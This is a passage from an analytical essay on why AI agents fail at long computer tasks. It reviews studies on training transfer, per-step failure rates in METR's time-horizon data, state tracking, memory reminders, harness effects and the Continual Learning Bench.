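| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
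| None | 80% | 48% |
| Short, self-contained tasks | 75% | 48% |
| Tasks with dependent steps | 85% | 65% |

Microsoft's explanation is that agents pick up bad habits in easy simulations, which never penalize looping or repeating an action that has no effect. The improvement on Hugging Face is fairly convincing, because the model ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 tasks, down from 15. The evidence that simple simulations do harm is weaker, because it rests on a five-point drop on one site, Allrecipes. That drop would be about two tasks if the Allrecipes test is as small as the Hugging Face one.

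The results from Bai and colleagues seem to point the other way. Training only on easy tasks beat training on a mix weighted towards hard ones, 36.9% to 34.5%. But the easy tasks covered a huge range of websites, while the hard ones came from a narrower set that the model began to overfit. Perhaps short tasks are useful practice when they come from thousands of sites but not when they all come from one, though neither experiment tested that directly.

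Training on such a wide range of tasks may be getting easier. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple, saves the traffic of real websites and replays it, and uses a language model to write new sites modelled on real ones. The team trained an 8-billion-weight model on thousands of these environments and reports that it beats open models of similar size on several web benchmarks. Recorded sites behave identically every time and can't block the agent. If the method works for checkouts and other pages that change records, it would remove the obstacle that Patel blames for slow progress in computer use.

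### New kinds of work

The customer-support training by Mehta and colleagues raised the model's score from 68.7% to 76.1% in a different simulated shop, a new application but the same kind of work. Toolathlon is a harder test, since its tasks include managing server software, grading coursework and matching stock records across databases. The gain there was equivalent to solving about seven more of its 108 tasks. The model also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three of its runs, up from 10. It took 33 turns per task, up from 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more checking of its own work.

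They credit the transfer to the realism of their simulated company and to the expert checklists. But they did not train the same model in a simpler environment for comparison, so any RL on tool use might have produced the same transfer.

Raoof and colleagues report the widest transfer. The average gain on the five benchmarks they kept out of development was as large as on the two they developed against. Success rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a health-records benchmark and from 9.3% to 44% on a finance benchmark. The model can't have learned much medicine from training on software bugs and computing questions. It probably already knew enough medicine and finance but was bad at running commands, reading the output and carrying on. If so, the training taught it a general skill of operating a harness, as the training-gap explanation predicts.

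Training on a narrower range of tasks transferred less. Two earlier models from other groups also started from Qwen3-32B and were each trained with RL on about 4,500 software tasks. They improved from 29% to around 40% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but their average across all seven benchmarks rose only from 22.8% to about 27%. The model Raoof and colleagues trained also differed in method and quantity of data, so task variety may not explain the whole difference.

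Agents clearly improve at new tasks in applications they have practised on. They also improve on unfamiliar websites, though how much depends on how varied the practice was and how closely it resembled the test. The evidence that they improve at new kinds of work is thinner and comes from short tasks. A Toolathlon task takes about 20 turns, whereas a task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. None of the five experiments tested its agent on tasks of that length, where the best models now fall furthest behind people.

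### What training on reasoning alone provides

Researchers could cleanly test the missing-capability explanation's claim about short-answer reasoning by training one of two copies of a model on mathematics and similar questions, then comparing both copies on agent tasks. The closest published comparisons use finished models that differ in other ways besides reasoning training.

Results from Bai and colleagues allow a comparison between reasoning and RL on web tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B comes in a standard version and a version trained to reason at length before answering. Before Bai and colleagues trained them, the standard version scored 26.2% on unfamiliar websites and the reasoning version scored 28.2%. On a sample of 300 tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 scored 29.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 25.6%. Reasoning therefore added two to four points, while RL on web tasks added almost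 17. The standard version overtook the reasoning version soon after that RL began.

Xi and colleagues tested many models without training them, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which come from the same family and differ mainly in R1's heavy training on reasoning. The table compares them with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B before and after its agent training.

| Environment | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
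|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied websites | 18% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| Web search | 27% | 40% | 19% | 38% |
| Crafting game | 57% | 93% | 42% | 91% |
| Grid world | 57% | 93% | 67% | 97% |
| Science laboratory | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 57% |

Reasoning training seems to help a great deal in small worlds with fixed rules, where an agent can work out most of a plan in advance. It added about 36 points in the crafting game and the grid world, compared with 10 to 14 points on the websites and in web search.

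R1's reasoning was almost no help in the simulated science laboratory. But Llama-3.1-70B, an older model without R1's reasoning training, scored 25% there, so a lack of scientific reasoning is unlikely to explain R1's failure. R1 may have struggled with the commands that the simulation accepts, which a 7-billion-weight model learned to handle with practice.

Raoof and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment. They started from an 8-billion-weight model that had already been trained to imitate 10,000 agent runs, then trained copies of it with RL on eight sources of tasks, holding everything else constant. The best source was a set of short programming puzzles. Each puzzle requires a single function of about 20 lines, with no searching through files and no long sequence of steps. Training on these raised the average score on three agent benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%. Three other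 sources contained bugs in code repositories, which look much more like the benchmark tasks, and RL on them gave averages of 15.1%, 15.6% and 17.4%.

This suggests that short problems can be very good practice for agents, although the model attempted the puzzles with tools, in a loop, so it was still practising as an agent. The earlier imitation was also essential. When Raoof and colleagues applied RL to Qwen3-8B without it, the average rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Qwen3-8B already had reasoning training, but that had not taught it to work in the harness, so RL had too few successes to reinforce. Laboratories put imitation or mid-training first because of this problem.

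These comparisons support the claim that short-answer reasoning is not enough by itself, at least for website and command-line tasks. They don't support the stronger claim that models lack a capability that practice can't provide, because a fairly small amount of practice provided much of what was missing. However, the evidence comes mostly from small models on short tasks, and small models have more to gain from copying larger ones.

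### The generalisation objection

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considers the most fundamental problem. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. Sutskever also suspected that laboratories take ideas for training environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would explain why models score so well on tests and then disappoint at work.

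The experiments above partly support his view. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks and chose the ones that most improved scores on three benchmarks, and Bai and colleagues built their training set from ten existing benchmarks and task collections. Both groups kept separate tests out of training, so their gains are not just memorised answers. But Bai and colleagues needed tens of thousands of attempts to raise success on new websites by 17 points, while most people can use an unfamiliar website at once. The limits of transfer are even plainer in Microsoft's date-picker experiment, where the model practised with sixty combinations of design and setting and still failed almost half the time on designs it had not seen. Some of those designs were odd, such as pickers for fiscal quarters, and the model did worse on them even before training, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar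 designs overstates the failure to generalise.

Companies are building environments to teach AI models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up such skills as they need them. If they won't, he argues, AI that can do most human jobs is not close, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He quotes Millidge, who compared the billions that labs spend on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into rules. Millidge saw the need for all this effort as a reason to expect progress to take somewhat longer.

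One reply is that AI laboratories pay for training once and every user benefits, whereas having a model learn Slack separately for each customer would waste a lot of effort. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, a faithful copy of Slack costs $300,000, which is 30 cents per person if a million people use the resulting agent. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, or even one week. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees, but says nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

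The shared-cost reply works well for the office software in most current environments but badly for the biologist's slides. In the expense claim, it covers the website but not what one employer regards as a reasonable dinner. Even with common tools, Mehta and colleagues found that their trained model remained weak on Toolathlon's server-monitoring tasks and on those using Notion, a note-taking application. They suggested that some abilities may need their own environments.

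Others reply to Patel that the environments only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a laboratory with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. This second argument is weak, since a laboratory might teach slide-making because customers will pay for it now. Such revenue also weakens Patel's dilemma, because an environment that earns back its cost within a year was worth building even if models learn on the job two years later.

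The most ambitious reply is that broad training may be what enables an agent to learn from experience, so developers need not choose between building skills in and having agents learn on the job. Mechanize's founders argued much the same when they compared agent training to GPT-3. In his own 2026 essay, Patel attributes a similar hope to the labs.

Bai and colleagues report a small result in which training taught a model to use what it had already seen. They told the model to keep notes and update them at every step, so that it could, for example, compare a second product with one it had seen earlier. Before RL, the model did no better with this instruction (26.2%) than with the standard prompt (27.4%). After RL, the model that kept notes did much better than one trained without them. Using earlier observations is a basic requirement for learning from experience, although these notes lasted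 only for a single task.

After training on more than 127,000 websites, the agent still failed 57% of short tasks on new ones, which suggests that the benefits of broad training may be limited. This is a weak test of Mechanize's proposal, though, because the model had only 8 billion weights and trained on one kind of work, while Mechanize proposes much larger and more varied training. No laboratory has published a test on the scale Mechanize proposes, so the claim that broad training will eventually produce quick learners rests mainly on the comparison with GPT-3.

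## Errors and lost state in long tasks

An agent can fail most of its long tasks even if it is good at every step they contain. Suppose each step goes right with probability *p* and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of its 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. Repairing a mistake helps as much as avoiding it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.5% and it completes about 61% of the tasks.

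Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that an agent can complete half the time:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. Poor results on long tasks therefore don't prove that an ability is missing, since they could come from occasional careless errors that more training might reduce.

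But independent mistakes don't explain the results on long computer tasks very well. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which have 27 checkpoints on average. If it passed checkpoints independently, it would need a success rate of about 94% on each, so its partial credit would also be about 94%, but it was 54.8%. The model must have missed many checkpoints on some tasks and few on others. Early mistakes that spoiled later work would produce this pattern, and so would tasks the model could not do at all.

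### A test based on the failure rate

Measuring how an agent's failure rate per step changes over a task could help separate unreliability from lost state. A merely unreliable agent should be about as likely to make an error at step 300 as at step 3, while an agent that loses track of its situation should make more errors as it goes on, because it has more to keep up to date and its early observations are further back in the record.

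Suppose two agents each complete 37% of 200-step tasks. One fails at a constant rate of 0.5% per step. The other's failure rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, reaching 1% at step 200. Their scores would differ on a benchmark of 400-step tasks. The first agent has a 37% chance of getting through each half of a task, so it completes 37% of 37%, or about 13%, of the tasks. The second agent's failure rate keeps climbing at the same pace, from 1% to 2% over the second half, so it completes only about 2% of the tasks.

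| Failure rate during the task | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Rising steadily | 78% | 37% | 2% |
| Falling | 52% | 37% | 22% |

The last row describes an agent that makes most of its mistakes early, perhaps by misunderstanding the task, and rarely fails if it starts correctly.

The test works only if the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones. In the expense claim, reconciling the receipts comes after collecting them and is harder, so the failure rate could rise even if the agent kept a perfect record of the situation.

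### What METR's data show about the failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Likewise, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

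If agents fail at a constant rate, their 80% horizon should be about a third of their 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not run a formal comparison. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, so Ord's model overestimated success on short tasks.

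The human results did not fit a constant failure rate either. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also warned that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern, even if each person failed at a constant rate.

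In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *S* is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, and *s* sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, *k* was about 0.37. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but *k* showed no clear trend. He concluded that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors throughout.

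This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate. If he and Hamilton are right, agents don't get worse as a task continues, and lost state can't be the main reason they fail. But the evidence for their curve is weak. Hamilton found that it fitted seven models better than METR's curve did and seven models worse. The two curves also differ at high reliability, where Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon are a factor of 20 apart.

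#### Why the curve can mislead

An agent's failure rate per step can fall across a set of tasks even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The agent completes 52% of 100-step tasks, 42% of 200-step tasks and 34% of 400-step tasks. A single constant rate that gave 52% at 100 steps would give 27% at 200 and 7% at 400. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on because it has failed most of the hard tasks by step 100, and nearly all the later successes come from easy ones.

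Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies to METR's curves in general. Any such curve that is shallow enough could come from tasks with constant or even rising failure rates, and METR's average slope is shallow enough. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases, because they would only trace the same curve more precisely.

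Zhao's remedy relies on METR running each agent on the same task several times. The chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run survives twice the total risk. A task with twice the risk is twice as long if the failure rate is constant, but less than twice as long if the rate rises. Both agents in the earlier example have a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task twice in a row. The agent with the constant rate has the same chance of completing a 400-step task once, but the agent with the rising rate has that chance at about 283 steps. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort this comparison, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

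None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found a model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the rate appeared to rise. By Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models in the two releases, making a task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long doubled the risk of failure. The evidence from the second release is less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models showed a rising rate in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

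These results are suggestive at best. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao notes that a rising rate could simply mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. AI assistants also did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

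Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when an agent attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Random careless slips would make repeated attempts disagree more often, so an agent's success seems to depend heavily on the particular task. This fits the uneven checkpoint scores on OSWorld 2.0.

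To find out whether the failure rate rises because agents lose track, researchers have to vary the length of one task while keeping its steps equally hard.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

There is a mathematical reason to expect language models to have trouble tracking state. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations one after another. If someone keeps swapping five cups around, a person watching can follow one swap at a time, but a model that must name the final arrangement in a single pass has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs and then combine the pairs, but longer sequences still need more rounds.

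In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Theorists think, but have not proved, that these circuits cannot follow arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. If they are right, no such transformer of fixed depth can follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in one pass.

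Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can follow any process with a fixed, finite set of states if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the input.

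Agents write text between their actions, so the limit on a single pass doesn't make state tracking impossible for them, but it does make them depend on what they have written. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that an agent will keep accurate notes and use them. The limit also doesn't cover every kind of tracking. Shallow circuits can count and add up long lists of numbers, so the theory doesn't explain why a model would lose the running total on an expense claim.

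#### Models that lose a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested models on this kind of running total. They gave each model a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

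Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task continued, as expected if the model was losing state. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones. When all of these were correct, the model was still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues suspect that errors lead to more errors because models are trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

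Larger models lasted for more turns but were no less affected by errors in their history. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and they could carry out many more steps within a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it could not reason first, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the missing-capability explanation, because reasoning training removed one cause of lost state. But in the tests that ran for thousands of steps, the model received all the instructions at once and nothing changed while it worked. An agent filing an expense claim, by contrast, has to notice if a new email changes the amount.

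#### Which part fails first

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a wrong total could come from a bad lookup, bad addition or losing track of the total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored such components separately over 400 steps, using Qwen3-8B, a small model, without reasoning. Each message contained a record with a code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, add the two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before.

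The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for adding stayed fairly steady at about 0.4% per step. But its failure rate at recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Serval's closer analysis complicates the apparent explanation that the model was losing state. The model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier in the second half than in the first. It missed codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which could occur only late in the task. It also wrongly claimed to recognise new codes, once in the first half and 39 times in the second. The task got harder because the model had more codes to remember and had to look further back. A failure rate can therefore rise because the task requires more memory, even if the model handles each demand as well as before.

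The counter was easy to disrupt, though it had looked reliable. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. Inserting a helpful list of the codes already seen had the same effect. In another experiment, he set one number in the model's own record 10 too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a short reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

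The model had apparently been copying its last number and adding one, without separately tracking how many messages had arrived. This takes little computation and works until something disturbs the count. An agent that adds each receipt to its last stated subtotal would have the same weakness, and the error from one misread receipt could stay in the total until the end.

Serval also tested keeping the irrelevant text and placing an exact reminder of the count before each message. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs with the reminder, but made errors in 15 runs without it. However, software supplied the correct count, and in real work the hard part is often knowing that count. Most of these experiments tested only one small model, and recognition errors were rarer in the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions.

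#### Long contexts

Serval's prompts were never longer than about 24,000 tokens, and all of them fit in the model's context window. Having information in the window therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Earlier studies that Serval reviews found that models do worse when the relevant passage is poorly placed, when irrelevant sentences surround it, and when the input is longer, even if the extra length is blank space.

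Dario Amodei suggested that models do worse on long inputs because they trained on shorter ones. If so, long-context degradation is a training gap, and laboratories could reduce it by training on longer contexts, though this would take more computing power. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Serval varied the length of training contexts, so their results can't confirm or refute his suggestion. Their results do show that the problem can begin at lengths far shorter than a long office task would produce.

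### How agents fail as tasks get longer

HORIZON, a benchmark from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is the largest attempt to sort long-task failures by cause. The researchers lengthened short tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They then collected 3,132 runs, mostly from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, in four domains: websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms.

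On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each increase in length had added one subtask as easy as the first, a 93% success rate per subtask would still have given about 74% at the fourth length. Independent errors therefore explain the drop poorly, unless the longer tasks were harder in other ways.

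The robot results are weak evidence about losing track, however, because the model wrote its whole plan in advance and a simulator carried it out. The model never saw the result of one action before choosing the next. A drop in success there reflects the difficulty of planning a longer sequence all at once.

To find the causes, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the failed runs and sort them into seven categories. Two people labelled 40 runs as a check. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.61 between the two people and 0.84 between a person and the model.

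| Domain | Tasks completed | Failures due to planning | Next largest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | Changes or faults in the website, 11.3% |
| Operating-system commands | 40.3% | 36.7% | Misunderstood instructions, 25.9% |
| Database queries | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | 5% or less |

Planning errors include taking steps in the wrong order, skipping a necessary step and choosing the wrong action. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory failure: either the information has dropped out of the context window or been left out of a summary, or it is still in the window but the agent ignores it. For example, an agent on a copy of a shopping site read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, then left the page and looked for the amount again.

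Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. They publish failure shares by domain and by model but not by task length, so readers can't check how the mix changes. Some of the shares also conflict. In one chart, memory problems and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of all failures, but the breakdown by model gives 20.8% for GPT-5-mini and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which can't average to 27.5%.

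They also conclude, more broadly, that larger or more capable models are unlikely to solve the problem on their own, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. They base this partly on the gap between the two models narrowing on the longest tasks. But when both models fail nearly every task, their scores will be close whether or not a more capable model could do better.

The other reason is the kinds of failure, where the difference between the models points the other way. Loss of information accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. How often an agent loses information evidently depends a lot on the model, so a better model might lose less still. Claude Sonnet 4 still failed about 60% of its runs, more often because of planning errors, changes in the environment and misunderstood instructions.

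Labeling a failure also doesn't show how to prevent it. An agent that skips a step may lack the ability to plan, or it may have had little practice at such tasks, in which case RL could teach it. Wang and colleagues compared two finished models from different companies. To show that more training would not help, they would have had to compare models given different amounts of training. Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that the larger ones lasted longer before failing.

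### Reminding the agent of what it knows

If agents fail because information in their record stops influencing what they do, bringing it back at the right moment should help. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026), a study from Meta, tested this by running a second model alongside the agent. At every step, the second model reads the latest messages and updates its notes on requirements, facts about the environment, and what the agent has already tried. It then sends the agent either a short reminder or nothing. The agent's weights, instructions and tools don't change. The notes cover a single task and don't carry over between sessions.

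In one example, a customer told an airline agent that he had Gold status, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on his claim, but with them it relied on the records.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the notes in the main experiments, which used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench.

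| Agent | Test | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet solved seven more of the 85 Terminal-Bench tasks and Opus two more, which could easily be luck. More than half of the tasks still failed, so forgotten information explains at most part of the shortfall.

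It is also unclear how much of the gain came from memory. When Sonnet was the agent, a stronger model, Opus, was watching it and could have helped simply by giving good advice. Wu and colleagues checked this by removing the notes, so that Opus could see only the recent messages. Sonnet then averaged 60.8% on τ²-Bench, compared with 61.2% for the full system in the same set of tests. The notes mattered more in the airline tasks, where the score was 78% with them and 62% without, but there were only 50 of those tasks. Opus gained less from watching itself, which may also be a sign that Sonnet's gain came partly from a stronger model's advice, though it could also mean that stronger models forget less.

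Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write the notes and reminders. Before training, its reminders made the agent slightly worse. After Qwen had learned to imitate a stronger model and then practised with RL, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks. The improvement is small, but it suggests that training can improve a model's ability to judge when to bring back old information. The training-gap explanation predicts this, although the agent here relies on a separate model for that skill.

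### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

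The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it. The higher score shows that Astra can learn a game by playing it when the software manages its record of play well. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that it lacked this ability. The foundation treats the standard score as the fair comparison between models, but the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do.

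The two scores don't show whether the weakness is in the model or the harness. A model that could decide what to keep from a long record might not need special software. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use its own context-management features. In that case, the standard harness was unfamiliar to the model, and some of the 37 points reflect training. Comparing the two harnesses on a model trained with neither would help separate these possibilities.

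## Carrying lessons forward in context, notes and memory stores

An agent that files expense claims for one employer could learn from its first ten claims, for example, that the claims website rejects large scans or that the finance team wants hotel breakfasts listed separately. Unless someone retrains the model, the agent can use those lessons on the eleventh claim only if they are in its context window.

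### Four ways to keep past experience

The simplest way to carry lessons forward is to keep the agent's earlier claims and actions, their results and any corrections in its context window. A model can get better at a task by reading such a record, which researchers call in-context learning. In an essay on his AI forecasts, Patel (2025) gives the example of writing with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model his version, its suggestions for the next one start to be useful. The model loses this improvement when the session ends.

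Keeping the full record in context leaves nothing out until the context window is full, but models often use long records badly. Epoch AI points to Vending-Bench, a test where models running a vending-machine business sometimes go off course and lose large sums with plenty of room left in the window. Mistakes in the record can also lead to more mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues found, so users sometimes give up and start a new chat.

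A compaction summary usually keeps the main facts and the current plan, but it can drop the reasons for earlier decisions. Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will often undo an optimisation they worked hard to find together, because the summary left out why they made it. An agent filing an expense claim might record that it split a hotel bill in two, but not that the website had rejected the bill as a single item. If it later tidied up the claim, it could merge the two halves again.

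Agents can also write notes for themselves in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Notes take up little space and survive when a session ends. But while the agent works, it has to judge which facts a fresh copy of itself will need and won't already know. A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one, because every later session starts from it. Notes also go out of date. If the employer raises the limit on dinners, the agent has to notice that its note is wrong and correct it. Notes that load every time also eventually fill the context window. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day will use up half of a million-token window in 50 days.

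A memory store avoids this problem by keeping records outside the window and loading only those a search returns. Chatbots already do this. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude saves information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. The store can grow almost without limit, but the agent sees only a few entries at a time, and it can miss a relevant one if it doesn't search or if the entry doesn't resemble the search terms. An agent that looks up the rules on dinners might miss a note saying that one client's staff can't accept gifts.

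### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested whether these methods help agents improve with experience. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems, usually a few dozen, that share a hidden structure. The agent is not told this structure and could not have learned it in training. The tasks cover software engineering, database queries, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, sales forecasting and poker.

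In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a set of Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

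In the radio task, the agent reads 90 scans and reports which channels have transmitters, including any that are silent at that moment. An agent that looks only at the current scan will miss the silent ones. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that someone with a memory could improve at it.

A strong model might do well on later problems just because it is strong. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its history and once with a fresh start for every problem. They then calculated a normalised gain:

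$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average scores with and without history, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its gain is 25%. The gain is zero if the agent makes no use of its history, and negative if the history lowers its score.

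#### What the agents gained

The table shows the average gain over the six domains. In the notepad system, the model rewrites its own notes at each turn. Mem0 extracts facts at each step and later retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact their records automatically.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
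|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Coding agent with compaction | 23.9% (Claude Code) | 14.6% (Codex) | – | – | – |
| Searched store (Mem0) | – | 20.2% | – | – | – |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | – | – | 9.4% |
| Playbook (ACE) | – | 8.6% | – | – | – |

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full record, achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. With GPT-5.4, the full record clearly beat the notepad and the ACE playbook, and Mem0 only matched it. Notes were ahead only with Gemini 3.1 Pro, by a difference within the margin of error. ACE was by far the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, against $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full record.

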